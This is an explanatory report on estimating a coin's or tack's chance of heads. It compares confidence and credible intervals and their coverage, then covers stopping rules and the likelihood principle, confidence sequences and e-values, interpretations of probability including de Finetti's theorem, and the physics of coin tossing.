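For 7 heads in 10 flips, the 95% Wald interval is 0.7 ± 0.284, or 0.416 to 0.984. For 10 heads in 10, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which is more precision than ten flips can justify.

Two other classical intervals avoid this failure. Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every θ for which h/n lies within 1.96 standard deviations of θ, with the standard deviation computed from that θ. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, excludes a θ only if, under that θ, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below 2.5 per cent.

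| 95 per cent interval | 7 heads in 10 | 10 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.416 to 0.984 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.397 to 0.892 | 0.722 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.692 to 1 |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.715 to 1 |
| Credible, Jeffreys' prior | 0.394 to 0.907 | 0.783 to 1 |

The credible intervals for 7 heads exclude 2.5 per cent of the posterior probability at each end. Those for 10 heads exclude 2.5 per cent at the lower end only, and so contain 97.5 per cent, because it would be odd to rule out θ = 1 after seeing nothing but heads.

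### Erratic coverage

To compute the coverage of the textbook interval for ten flips by hand, we choose a θ, find which of the eleven possible counts give an interval containing it, and add up the probabilities of those counts. If θ is 0.5, the counts from 3 to 7 qualify, and the coverage is 912/1024, or 0.891. If θ is 0.7, the counts from 4 to 8 qualify, and the coverage is 0.840. The interval for 4 heads ends at 0.7036, so when θ rises past that point, the count of 4 no longer qualifies and the coverage falls from 0.835 to 0.800.

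More flips do not remove these jumps. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that for a fair coin the coverage is 0.951 with 17 flips, 0.904 with 18 and only 0.919 with 40. If θ is 0.005, the coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at 591 flips, then drops to 0.792 at 592. They also found that the usual advice in 11 popular textbooks on when the interval is safe, such as having nθ and n(1-θ) both above 5, is unreliable. A fair coin flipped 40 times easily passes that test, despite its coverage of 0.919. They concluded that nobody should use the textbook interval.

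For 40 flips or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson's interval and the credible interval from Jeffreys' prior. With ten flips, the Jeffreys interval has a coverage of 0.979 at θ = 0.5 and 0.924 at θ = 0.7. Averaged over all values of θ, its coverage is very close to 95 per cent even for small n, but it falls well below that in narrow bands near the ends of the scale. For example, if θ is 0.782, ten heads in ten flips give an interval that starts at 0.783 and so just excludes θ, and the coverage is 0.868. They remove these dips by lowering the start of the all-heads interval to the Clopper–Pearson value, 0.692, which raises the coverage at 0.782 to 0.954.

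The Bayesian Jeffreys interval does well on the classical test of coverage because it is closely related to the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 7 heads in 10 flips, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from the 2.5 per cent point of Beta(7, 4) to the 97.5 per cent point of Beta(8, 3). The Jeffreys interval takes both points from Beta(7.5, 3.5), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two distributions. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage for every θ by counting the whole probability of the observed result in each tail, so its coverage is usually well above 95 per cent. The Jeffreys interval counts roughly half of that probability in each tail.

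For more than 40 flips, Brown and colleagues preferred a simpler method that Alan Agresti and Brent Coull had proposed in 1998. It adds about two heads and two tails to the counts and then uses the textbook formula. These imaginary flips improve classical intervals, as they do classical estimates. For 7 heads in 10 flips, the method gives an interval of 0.392 to 0.894.

### Nine heads and three tails

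An interval's coverage depends on what counts as repeating the experiment. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) gives a much-used example. A coin lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times, and we want to know whether it favours heads. One experimenter planned 12 flips, and another planned to flip until the third tail, which came on the twelfth flip.

The classical test works out a p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to heads as the observed one. With 12 planned flips, that means 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads:

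(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 0.073.

With flipping until the third tail, it means 9 or more heads before that tail, which happens when the first 11 flips contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 0.033.

At the usual 5 per cent level, the experimenter who flipped until the third tail can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but the one who planned 12 flips cannot.

The unbiased estimate also changes with the plan. With 12 planned flips it is h/n, here 9/12, or 0.75. For the other plan, we can again average the first-flip rule over all the equally probable orders that fit the data. The last flip must be a tail, so only the first 11 flips can change places, and 9 of them are heads. The average is 9/11, or 0.818.

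For 9 heads and 3 tails, the likelihood is 220θ^9(1-θ)^3 if the plan was to flip 12 times. It is 55θ^9(1-θ)^3 if the plan was to flip until the third tail, because only 55 of the 220 orders end with a tail. The 220 and the 55 cancel in Bayes' rule, so a uniform prior gives a Beta(10, 4) posterior under both plans, with a mean of 0.714 and a probability of 0.046 that θ is below one half.

Wolpert finds the same pattern in the running example of seven heads and three tails. The p-value is 0.172 if the experimenter planned ten flips and 0.090 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. The posterior probability that θ is below one half is 0.113 under either plan.

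Statisticians had argued over this well before 1976, including at a meeting in London in July 1959 recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Leonard Savage described an observer who finds 6 red-eyed flies in a sample of 100, having planned either to examine 100 flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. He held that the result has the same import under either plan. In the discussion, Dennis Lindley was disappointed that nobody had taken this up and asked whether anyone wanted estimates that took account of the stopping rule. Maurice Bartlett answered that the unbiased estimate is 6/100 if the observer planned to examine 100 flies and 5/99 if the plan was to stop at the sixth red-eyed one, but he agreed that unbiasedness is unimportant.

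One classical reply is that the choice of plan is not arbitrary. Kubiak (2014), in *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips' Stopping Rule Problem*, considers a sample of 12 young koalas, 3 of them male, and the hypothesis that half of all young koalas are male. The plan of stopping at the third male adds a fact about order, that the last koala was male, and order is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Kubiak therefore prefers the analysis for a fixed sample. This would help when the plan is unknown, but not when the experimenter really did stop at the third male, because the fixed-sample p-value is then not the error rate of the experiment that took place.

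### The likelihood principle

Savage's claim about the flies is an instance of the likelihood principle. The principle holds that two results, whether from the same experiment or different ones, provide the same evidence about θ if their likelihood functions for θ are proportional. It follows directly from Bayes' rule with a fixed prior. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum showed that it also follows from two premises that do not involve priors and that many classical statisticians accept. The lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* give a later, clearer version of the proof.

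According to the conditionality premise, when an experimenter picks one of two experiments at random and carries it out, the evidence is whatever that experiment provides, and the other experiment is irrelevant. The usual illustration is a laboratory with an accurate instrument and a poor one, where chance decides which is free. Someone who gets the accurate instrument should report its accuracy, not the average accuracy of the two.

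Under the indifference premise, two possible results of a single experiment provide the same evidence about θ if they are equally probable at every value of θ. An example is two sequences of flips with the same numbers of heads and tails in different orders.

To apply the premises to 9 heads and 3 tails, imagine an experimenter who picks the 12-flip plan with probability 1/5 and the third-tail plan with probability 4/5. The probability of picking the 12-flip plan and then getting 9 heads and 3 tails is

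1/5 × 220θ^9(1-θ)^3 = 44θ^9(1-θ)^3.

The probability of picking the third-tail plan and getting the same counts is

4/5 × 55θ^9(1-θ)^3 = 44θ^9(1-θ)^3.

These are equal for every θ, so by the indifference premise the two results provide the same evidence. By the conditionality premise, each provides the same evidence as it would if the plan had not been picked at random. So 9 heads and 3 tails provide the same evidence under both plans. The same argument works for any pair of proportional likelihoods if the picking probabilities are chosen to make the two products equal.

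A short further step shows that stopping rules in general are irrelevant. The probability of a sequence under any stopping plan is θ^h(1-θ)^t times the probability that the plan would continue after each earlier flip and stop after the last one, and this second factor depends on the flips but not on θ. The notes use an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu, the sequence T H T T H H T H H H. It could come from a plan to toss ten times, to stop at the sixth head, to stop at the first three heads in a row, or to stop when heads lead tails by two. Under the likelihood principle, we do not need to know which plan was used.

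Anyone who uses p-values has to reject one of the premises. A statistician who reports 0.073 after picking the 12-flip plan and 0.033 after picking the other accepts conditionality, because each p-value ignores the plan not used. The statistician must therefore deny that results with equal probabilities for every θ always provide equal evidence. This denial makes more sense if evidence includes the error rate of the method that produced the result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds this view of evidence, disputes Birnbaum's proof itself. In a comment on the blog post *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), Mayo says that judging a result by the experiment actually performed cannot be a reason to discard every error rate.

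### Flipping until the answer looks right

The main objection to ignoring stopping rules is that they change how often people reach wrong conclusions. Basu's plan, for example, is to stop when heads lead by two. A fair coin will eventually reach that lead with probability 1. If this takes n flips, the share of heads is 1/2 + 1/n, which is always above one half and averages 0.693 over repeated experiments.

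An experimenter can also keep flipping until an ordinary interval excludes the true value. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated 10,000 runs of a fair coin and computed an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every flip from the 100th to the 4,000th. In 42 per cent of the runs, at least one interval missed 0.5. In 12 per cent of the runs, two of the intervals did not overlap.

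At the 1959 meeting, Peter Armitage argued that someone who deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis will mislead any reader who does not know the stopping plan. He thought this made methods that take account of the plan look more attractive. He also asked whether stopping this way would mislead a Bayesian.

Savage replied that nobody can be sure of reaching a conclusion the data do not justify. Suppose an urn holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, and we draw with replacement, which is like flipping a tack whose chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4. Each red ball multiplies the ratio of the mostly-red urn's probability to the other's by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To raise the ratio from 1 to above 10, an experimenter has to keep drawing until red leads by three. If the urn is mostly black, the probability of ever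 succeeding is only 1/27. In general, the probability of ever raising the ratio tenfold in favor of a false hypothesis is at most 1/10, however long the experimenter continues.

The reply is weaker when θ can take any value. An experimenter who keeps flipping a fair coin is certain to reach a point where the 95 per cent credible interval from a uniform prior excludes 0.5, and can stop there. But a uniform prior gives an exactly fair coin probability zero. If the experimenter used the same plan on many coins whose chances of heads were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 95 per cent of the intervals would still contain θ. As with estimates, the Bayesian method is right on average over the prior but can fail at a particular θ.

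People who think the coin may well be exactly fair should put a lump of prior probability on 0.5. If the lump is one half and the rest of the prior is uniform, the probability that the coin is fair is 0.41 after 9 heads and 3 tails. When the coin is fair, an experimenter who flips for as long as necessary has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever getting that probability below 0.05. David Cox objected at the meeting that such a prior partly prejudges the question, because it gives very little probability to values close to but not equal to 0.5. Savage conceded that this kind of prior often misrepresents what people believe, but saw no reason to adopt a method that fits no prior.

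The two camps also accuse each other of cheating. The statistician I. J. Good used to joke that a classical statistician can cheat by leaving to catch a plane as soon as the result is significant. Mayo answered that this is not allowed under classical theory, which requires the error rate of the whole plan, whereas a Bayesian may ignore the plan and so is the one allowed to cheat. Mayo also rejects the complaint that p-values depend on the experimenter's intentions, because a person who tries again and again has done something different from a person who flips 12 times, and the possible outcomes are different too. That is true of the plan someone carried out. But the p-value for 12 flips also assumes that the experimenter would have stopped there even after a disappointing result, and often even the experimenter doesn't know whether that is true.

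Savage had learned the principle from George Barnard in 1952, but by 1959 Barnard had partly retreated from it. Barnard still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses. He now thought it mattered when testing whether the data fit a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. For example, if someone tests for extrasensory perception until the result reaches the one in ten thousand significance level, we should look at how long that took.

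### When the plan carries information

The likelihood principle applies to everything the experimenter observed, and a report may leave some of it out. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, describes an experimenter who flips four times but reports only the first three flips if the fourth was a tail. If the report lists one head and two tails, anyone who knows the plan can infer a third tail, so the correct likelihood is θ(1-θ)^3, which peaks at 1/4. The three reported flips alone would give θ(1-θ)^2, which peaks at 1/3. Lindsey therefore accepts the stopping-rule principle only under certain conditions, including that the decision to stop not depend on flips that the report omits.

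Lindsey also points out that an experimenter waiting for the third tail has to watch each flip, and so sees the order as well as the counts. A strictly regular order, such as a head on every fifth flip, is evidence against the model itself. Lindsey's point resembles Barnard's position and gives the two schools some common ground. Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule when estimating θ within a model and still look at other features of the data, including how long it took to stop, when checking whether the model holds.

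Some Bayesian methods also break the likelihood principle. Jeffreys' rule uses the information in the whole experiment, which depends on the plan. Ten planned flips provide ten times as much as one, so the prior keeps the shape of Beta(1/2, 1/2). But a plan to stop at the third tail takes 3/(1-θ) flips on average, each providing 1/(θ(1-θ)), so its information is 3/(θ(1-θ)^2), and the prior has the shape

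θ^(-1/2)(1-θ)^(-1).

For 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior mean is then 9.5/13, or 0.731, if the plan was to flip 12 times, and 9.5/12.5, or 0.760, if the plan was to stop at the third tail. For the running data, the posterior probability that θ is below one half is 0.102 with ten planned flips and 0.070 with the third-tail plan. A person's beliefs about a coin should not depend on when somebody intends to stop flipping it, so this dependence is a problem for default priors but not for priors that represent beliefs.

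### Intervals for any stopping time

Ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a plan fixed in advance. A 95 per cent confidence sequence removes this restriction by giving an interval after every flip, such that with probability at least 0.95 all the intervals contain θ. An experimenter can stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval will miss θ at most 5 per cent of the time. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that these two guarantees are equivalent. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in the 1960s, and Robbins used a method that works neatly for coins.

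Suppose we want to test a particular value, θ0. Take the earlier gambler who starts with one dollar and divides all the money between heads and tails by the add-one rule, but let the odds be those that would be fair if the chance of heads were θ0. If the rule gives heads a probability q, a head multiplies the money by q/θ0 and a tail multiplies it by (1-q)/(1-θ0). When θ0 is the true chance, the average multiplier is

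θ0 × q/θ0 + (1-θ0) × (1-q)/(1-θ0) = 1.

So the gambler's money stays at one dollar on average, and no plan for when to stop can raise that. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. If the probability of this were above 1/20, the average at the end would be more than one dollar, which is impossible. The probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is therefore at most 1/20.

Multiplying the add-one probabilities together gives the average of the likelihood over a uniform prior. After h heads and t tails the gambler therefore has

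(average over all θ of θ^h(1-θ)^t) / (θ0^h(1-θ0)^t).

For 9 heads and 3 tails, the average likelihood is 1/(13 × 220), or 1/2860. The likelihood for a fair coin is 1/4096. The ratio is 4096/2860, or about 1.43, well below 20. The data from the running example give a ratio of 0.78, which is the 78 cents found earlier.

The confidence sequence contains every θ0 whose ratio is below 20. Any beta distribution could replace the uniform one as a weight. The guarantee would still hold even if the weights were a poor guess, though the intervals might be wider.

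| Data | Clopper–Pearson interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.267 to 0.963 |
| 9 heads in 12 | 0.428 to 0.945 | 0.340 to 0.972 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.692 to 1 | 0.583 to 1 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.647 to 0.750 |

The interval for 9 heads in 12 is the same whether the experimenter planned 12 flips or waited for the third tail, because the 220 and the 55 cancel again. Pace and Salvan point out that these intervals obey the likelihood principle and also have a classical guarantee. In Bayesian terms, each interval leaves out the values whose posterior density is less than 1/20 of their prior density, so it always holds at least 95 per cent of the posterior probability. For 9 heads in 12 it holds 99.8 per cent.

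After 1,000 flips, the confidence sequence's interval is about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary one. In 12 flips it takes 11 heads to push the ratio for a fair coin above 20, whereas an ordinary two-sided test rejects fairness at 10. Someone who is certain to flip exactly 12 times therefore loses some power by using the sequence and does not need its protection. Pace and Salvan consider the disadvantage moderate. In their simulations with normally distributed measurements, checked after every observation from the 10th to the 4,000th, ordinary 95 per cent intervals missed the true value at some point in 54 per cent of runs. The matching confidence sequence, with weights centred on the true value, missed in 2.3 per cent.

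Some tension with the likelihood principle remains despite the guarantee. Suppose the nine heads came first. The gambler would then have had 512/10, or 51.2 dollars, and an experimenter waiting for 20 dollars would have stopped and rejected the fair coin. After the three tails, the ratio falls to 1.43. A classical statistician may keep the earlier rejection, since the guarantee covers all times at once, but someone who follows the likelihood principle must use only the final counts. Pace and Salvan use the final counts, partly because the intervals calculated along the way may have no values in common.

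### Recent work

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reforms in statistics, calls this family of methods the most technically novel development of that decade. Statisticians now call the gambler's winnings an e-value. Dividing 1 by the winnings, and capping the result at 1, gives a p-value that stays valid under continuous checking, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains for survey experiments. For 9 heads and 3 tails, this p-value is 0.70, compared with 0.073 and 0.033 for the two fixed plans.

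The review also points out that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, are not always immune to stopping rules, contrary to a common belief. The ratio above is a Bayes factor against the single value θ0, and by the gambler's argument its 1 in 20 limit holds for any stopping plan. The argument can fail when the hypothesis under test covers a range of values. Suppose we compare "θ is above one half" with "θ is at most one half" and spread a uniform prior over each. One head makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the upper half, and one tail makes them 1 to 3. If the coin is exactly fair, the odds average 5/3 after one flip, so the bet favours the gambler and the 1 in 20 limit no longer holds. Savage had recognised this problem in 1959, when he admitted that a determined experimenter can almost surely mislead a Bayesian about the sign of a number very close to zero.

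The later *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* gives the gambler more freedom by letting each bet depend on all the earlier results, and reports that this approach can reproduce or improve on any other confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) extends the beta-weighted version to measurements that are not coin flips. Exact sequences are available for coin flips, but where they are not, statisticians use approximate ones, for which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee. The experimenter may check and stop freely only after a large enough initial sample, and even then the error rate is only approximately right.

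*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to decide when to declare that a chance is practically 0 or 1. The experimenter waits until the whole interval lies within a chosen margin of 0 or 1, and the probability of ever making a false declaration is then at most 5 per cent. With a margin of 0.01 and uniform weights, if every flip landed heads, the declaration would take 984 flips. An experimenter who fixed the number of flips in advance and used the Clopper–Pearson interval would need 368.

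## Whether there is a chance to be estimated

All the methods so far assume that a tack has a chance of heads, θ, which stays the same from one flip to the next. Classical statisticians estimate θ and Bayesians put a distribution on it, but we can't learn from either calculation what kind of thing θ is. On one account it is a frequency, on another it is a physical tendency of the tack, and on a third it does not exist.

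### What θ might be

On the frequency account, the chance of heads is the share of heads in some class of flips, which *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* calls the reference class. The class can't be just the ten flips we made, because θ would then equal h/n by definition and that estimate could never be wrong. Von Mises and others therefore used the limit that the share of heads would approach if the flips went on forever. But a tack wears out, so nobody will ever produce that sequence, and something about the tack now must fix the limit's value. The share also need not approach θ. The law of large numbers guarantees this only with probability 1, so using it to define probability would be circular.

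The propensity account, which the philosopher Karl Popper defended, treats θ as a tendency of the tack and the throw, much as fragility is a tendency of glass to break, and treats a long run of flips as evidence of it. This gives a chance to a single flip, and it suits the radium atom. But tendencies run only from causes to effects, whereas we can also calculate the probability of a cause given its effect. Suppose someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. If the second ball is red, the first was certainly black, but the second draw had no tendency to make the first ball black. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, used urn draws to argue that probabilities express logical inference, which need not follow physical causes. Philosophers call the problem for propensities Humphreys' paradox. If the paradox means that propensities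 break the ordinary rules of probability, they can't be used in Bayes' rule. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, records Donald Gillies's argument that the paradox doesn't force this conclusion.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that chances exist. He thought a probability always belongs to a person, and his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the rate at which that person would exchange an uncertain sum for a certain one. This is close to the betting price described earlier. But people seem able to be wrong about a tack. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.1 on every flip, treats the flips as independent, and then watches 700 heads in 1,000. Their beliefs obey the rules of probability throughout, and their probability for the next flip is still 0.1. Most of us would call them mistaken about the tack, but de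 Finetti could say only that their beliefs differ from ours. The statistician I. J. Good suspected that even de Finetti sometimes thought of a biased coin as having a physical probability, though he would perhaps avoid saying so in print.

### From chance to belief

Suppose you know that a tack's chance of heads is 0.7. How strongly should you expect heads on the next flip? Nearly everyone answers 0.7, and the philosopher David Lewis called the rule behind this answer the Principal Principle. Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, gives Lewis's formal version. Let C be any reasonable set of starting degrees of belief, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at time t. Then

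C(A | X and E) = x.

Evidence about an outcome is admissible, roughly, if it bears on that outcome only through the outcome's chance. The results of earlier flips are admissible, so someone who knows the chance of heads is 0.7 should still expect heads to degree 0.7 after ten tails in a row. A film of the next flip landing is not admissible, because it shows the outcome directly.

The Bayesian calculation uses the principle twice. In the example of the bag of three coins, we multiplied the prior probability of the coin with θ = 0.75 by 0.75 after a head. The prior is a degree of belief, so the number that multiplies it has to be one too, and the principle lets us use the coin's chance as that number. We use the principle again when we predict the next flip by averaging θ over the posterior, because each θ in that average stands for how strongly someone who knew the chance was θ would expect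 heads.

The rules of probability don't require a person's degree of belief in heads to match its known chance. Someone who knows that the chance is 0.7 but believes in heads only to degree 0.3 would sell a $1 bet on heads for 30 cents, though it is worth 70 cents on average. The seller could still get lucky, so this is not a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss. Masterton takes up the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's question of why, and how, chance should constrain what a rational person expects. The Principal Principle, which requires belief to match known chance, answers only the "how". A frequentist can explain why following it pays over a long series of bets, but has a weaker explanation for someone who will flip the tack once.

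### Exchangeable flips

If there is no θ, de Finetti owes an explanation of why calculations with θ work. He gave one in a theorem about beliefs. A person's beliefs about a series of flips are exchangeable if the person judges every order of the same numbers of heads and tails to be equally probable. This judgment concerns only the flips, which anyone can watch, and does not mention θ. If someone's beliefs are exchangeable for series of every length, then exactly one distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 satisfies

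P(sequence) = the average of θ^h(1-θ)^t over that distribution

for every sequence. The person therefore believes exactly what they would believe if somebody had drawn θ from this distribution and then made independent flips with that chance.

To check this on three flips, suppose a person thinks that 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads are equally probable and that the order doesn't matter. Each number of heads then has probability 1/4, divided equally among its possible orders.

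| Heads in three flips | Number of orders | The person's probability for each order | Average under a uniform distribution for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | average of θ^3 = 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | average of θ^2 - θ^3 = 1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/12, by symmetry |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4, by symmetry |

The last two columns agree, although the person never thought about θ. But the probabilities for three flips aren't enough to identify the uniform distribution. Drawing a tack at random from a bag in which half the tacks have a 0.211 chance of heads and half have a 0.789 chance gives exactly the same four probabilities. The two distributions first differ at four flips, where the bag gives four heads a probability of 0.194 rather than 0.2. Identifying the distribution requires beliefs about series of every length.

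A distribution for θ may not exist unless the series of tosses can go on indefinitely. For example, two draws without replacement from an urn holding one red and one black ball are exchangeable, since red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2. Two reds have probability 0, so if a distribution for θ, the chance of red, produced these probabilities, the average of θ^2 would have to be 0. Then θ would be 0 for certain, and the first ball could never be red. De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply because there is no third ball, so the series cannot go on.

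A real tack can't be flipped forever either, but Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published a version of the theorem for finite series in 1980. Suppose a person's beliefs about n flips are exchangeable, and we look only at the first k. Given the total number of heads, the first k flips are like k draws without replacement from an urn of n balls, one for each flip. If we put each ball back after drawing it, the draws would be independent, with θ equal to the share of heads in the urn. The two ways of drawing can give different results only if we draw some ball twice, which has probability at most k(k-1)/(2n). So, for any event in the first k flips, the person's probability is within k(k-1)/(2n) of what some distribution for θ would give.

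For two draws from two balls the limit is 1/2, and the urn reaches it, since the probability that the colours differ is 1 without replacement and 1/2 with it. For ten flips of a tack that could be flipped 1,000 times, the limit is 0.045, and it goes to zero as n grows. The argument also shows that, for de Finetti, θ is the share of heads in a very long series and a prior is an opinion about that share. Spohn, in *Chance and Necessity*, reinterprets de Finetti's position to build an account in which people project chances onto the world.

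### Add-constant rules without θ

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and, later, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap derived add-constant rules from assumptions about predictions alone. Johnson assumed exchangeability and that the probability of an outcome on the next trial depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of trials. If a tack can also come to rest leaning against a wall, the second assumption means that the probability of heads after 7 heads in 10 flips is the same however the other three flips divided between tails and leaning. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so if we move one past result from tails to leaning, the probability of leaning must rise by exactly as much as the probability of tails falls. For this to hold whatever the counts are, each probability must be a straight-line function of its count.

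With only heads and tails, Johnson's assumption is empty, because the number of tails is always n - h. We have to assume the straight line instead. Let f be the probability of heads after h heads in n flips, and g the probability if one more flip lands tails. If that flip lands heads instead, the probability is g + d, where d is the slope of the line for n + 1 flips. By exchangeability, a head followed by a tail is as probable as a tail followed by a head:

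f(1 - g - d) = (1 - f)g.

The fg terms cancel, leaving g = f(1 - d). Each new flip therefore multiplies the whole line by 1 - d, including its slope. If the old slope was e, then d = (1 - d)e, which rearranges to 1/d = 1/e + 1. The reciprocal of the slope goes up by 1 with every flip, so the slope after n flips is 1/(n + k) for some constant k. The line's height at h = 0 shrinks by the same factors, from the starting probability m to km/(n + k). Putting the two together gives

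probability of heads = (h + km)/(n + k),

the add-constant rule with k imaginary flips and a prior guess of m. The two-ball urn fits the same formula with m = 1/2 and k = -2. After one red ball, it gives red a probability of (1 - 1)/(1 - 2) = 0. A negative k always means that the balls will run out.

Carnap hoped to find one correct rule by logic alone but ended up with a range of rules. He treated all outcomes alike, which makes m equal to 1/2 for a coin, and used λ for what this report calls k. With λ = 0 the prediction is h/n, and as λ grows the prediction moves towards 1/2 whatever the flips have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the choice of λ looks arbitrary. This repeats the argument over priors, because choosing λ amounts to choosing a beta prior.

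### Are the two schools compatible?

In the 2023 retrospective, Heckerman uses de Finetti's theorem to argue that the Bayesian and frequentist frameworks are "fully compatible". Anyone whose beliefs are exchangeable believes as if there were an unknown chance θ, so the frequentist picture can fit inside the Bayesian one. Heckerman concludes that we need not choose between them.

De Finetti's theorem lets a Bayesian who doubts that chances exist use the same formula for the flips, θ^h(1-θ)^t, as a classical statistician. But it also produces a distribution over θ, which a classical statistician refuses to use for a single tack. The theorem concerns what people believe, so it can't show that the tack has a chance of heads. Two people with exchangeable beliefs may have different distributions, and a classical statistician will want to know which of them, if either, is right about the tack.

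The two schools also still disagree about method. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) reduces the quarrel to two questions. The classical statistician asks, "where did you get that prior?", and the Bayesian replies, "where did you get that sample space?", meaning the set of results that might have happened but didn't. Lindley also insists that the Bayesian approach is more than the classical one with a prior added, and that moving from one to the other would take a scientific revolution. This is hard to reconcile with Heckerman's peaceful view.

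Being certain that flips are exchangeable is also a strong assumption. Suppose a machine produces strictly alternating heads and tails for 100 flips. Someone with exchangeable beliefs and a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 51/102, or one half, on the next flip, and will stay near one half however long the pattern lasts. Like the regular order in Lindsey's example, the pattern is evidence against the model, so it matters whether real flips are exchangeable.

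### Why a coin flip is nearly predictable

A flipped coin obeys Newton's laws, and its launch determines how it will land. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a coin-flipping machine, and that a coin launched exactly the same way landed exactly the same way.

Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe Joseph Keller's analysis of an ideal coin, which has no thickness, turns end over end, meets no air resistance and doesn't bounce. If it leaves the hand heads up at speed u, it returns to the same height after a time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It lands heads if its number of turns is within a quarter of a whole number. A coin launched at 2.45 metres a second and 20 turns a second rises about 31 centimetres, stays up for half a second, makes ten turns and lands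 heads. With the same spin, a launch about 3 per cent faster or slower gives tails. Doubling both the speed and the spin gives 40 turns, and a change in speed of less than 1 per cent is then enough to give tails.

People can't control their thumbs precisely, so their launches are scattered over many narrow bands that alternate between heads and tails. Nearly any smooth scatter puts about half of the launches in heads bands, and Keller proved that the coin becomes exactly fair only as speed and spin grow without limit. This is the strongest case for a physical θ in a predictable world, because the chance of one half hardly depends on the details of the scatter or on what anyone knows about it.

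Real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out the effect in 2007. The coin spins around a fixed axis, and what matters is the angle ψ (psi) between that axis and the line through the centre of the coin at right angles to its faces. If the coin starts flat with heads up, then after it has turned through an angle φ (phi), the upward part of the heads side's direction is

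cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ.

Heads is on top whenever this is positive. At ψ = 90 degrees the coin turns end over end, the expression is just cos φ, and each side is on top half the time. At any other angle the first term tips the balance towards the starting side, which is on top for a share

1/2 + arcsin(cot²ψ)/π

of each turn. At 80 degrees the share is 0.51. At 61 degrees it is 0.60, and at 45 degrees or less the coin never turns over at all, though to a spectator it may look like a proper flip. The formula also answers a puzzle that Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who worked on the 350,757-flip study, raises in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*. Wagenmakers couldn't see why a coin that has already turned over should "remember" its starting side, and eventually had ChatGPT write a simulator. The coin needs no memory, because the wobble favours the same side on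 every turn.

Diaconis and colleagues filmed people's flips with a high-speed camera, measured the angle, and predicted that a coin lands on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time. Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, says that telling 51 per cent from 50 would take about 250,000 flips. That is more than needed, since 40,000 flips would already put the two figures four standard deviations apart.

### Jaynes's jar lid

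Jaynes drew a harsher conclusion from the same physics. The statistician Harald Cramér had called the probabilities of a die's faces physical constants of that die, and Jaynes's draft chapter *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994) sets out to refute this with the lid of a pickle jar. The lid is a biased coin, because its centre of gravity lies off its geometrical centre. Jaynes counted the inside as heads, tossed the lid about six feet up, and let it fall on a linoleum floor:

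| Way of tossing | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Steady spin, launched to keep heads on top | 100 | 99 |
| Steady spin, launched to keep tails on top | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on edge like a top before falling | 100 | 0 |
| Turning end over end | 100 | 54 |

The uneven weight decided the result when the lid spun on its edge but had no visible effect when it turned end over end. Jaynes concluded that a coin has no physical probability. Anyone who thinks one way of tossing is the fair one must define it precisely, including the height of the toss. Jaynes called the underlying error the Mind Projection Fallacy, in which people mistake their own ignorance for a property of nature.

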